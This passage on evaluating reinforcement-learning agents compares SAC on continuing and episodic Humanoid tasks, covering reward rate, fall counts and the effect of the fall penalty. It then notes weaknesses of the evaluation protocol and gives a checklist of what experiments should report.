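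They also deployed the learned policies for 10,000 steps and counted the resets. On Humanoid, SAC agents trained on the continuing task earned an average reward of 8.0 per step, compared with 6.2 for agents trained on the episodic version. But the first group fell about 164 times, while the second fell between one and two times. Average reward already includes the 10-point penalty for each fall, so by that measure the first group did better despite falling more. The owner of a real robot might consider falls worse than that penalty implies, and average reward alone would not show how often the robot fell.

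A further experiment raised the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 and left it out of the score, so that all agents were measured the same way. SAC's reward rate on Humanoid hardly changed (7.64 and 7.61), but falls dropped from 215 to 2. The penalty is therefore a training setting as well as a statement of how bad a fall is, and engineers can tune it against a fixed criterion just as they tune γ.

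The protocol has some weaknesses. The learning curves show the performance of agents that are still exploring, and 10,000 steps may be too few if rewards stay correlated for long. The curves also show the best of the tested settings, with no fresh runs to confirm its performance.

### Reporting checklist

- The evaluation criterion and the reason for it, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ or the number of steps if it has one
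- Any second measure, such as start-up losses or the number of failures
- Every training γ tried, with its horizon in steps and in seconds, and the other settings tuned for each
- The length of a time step, and whether rewards are per step or per unit of time
- Time limits in training and evaluation, how the algorithm treats them, and whether the agent sees the clock
- Whether the policy was frozen or still learning during the measurement
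- The start states, the warm-up period and the number of steps measured
- The number of training runs, the standard error and how it accounts for correlated rewards
- The score of a simple baseline, such as random actions or a hand-written policy
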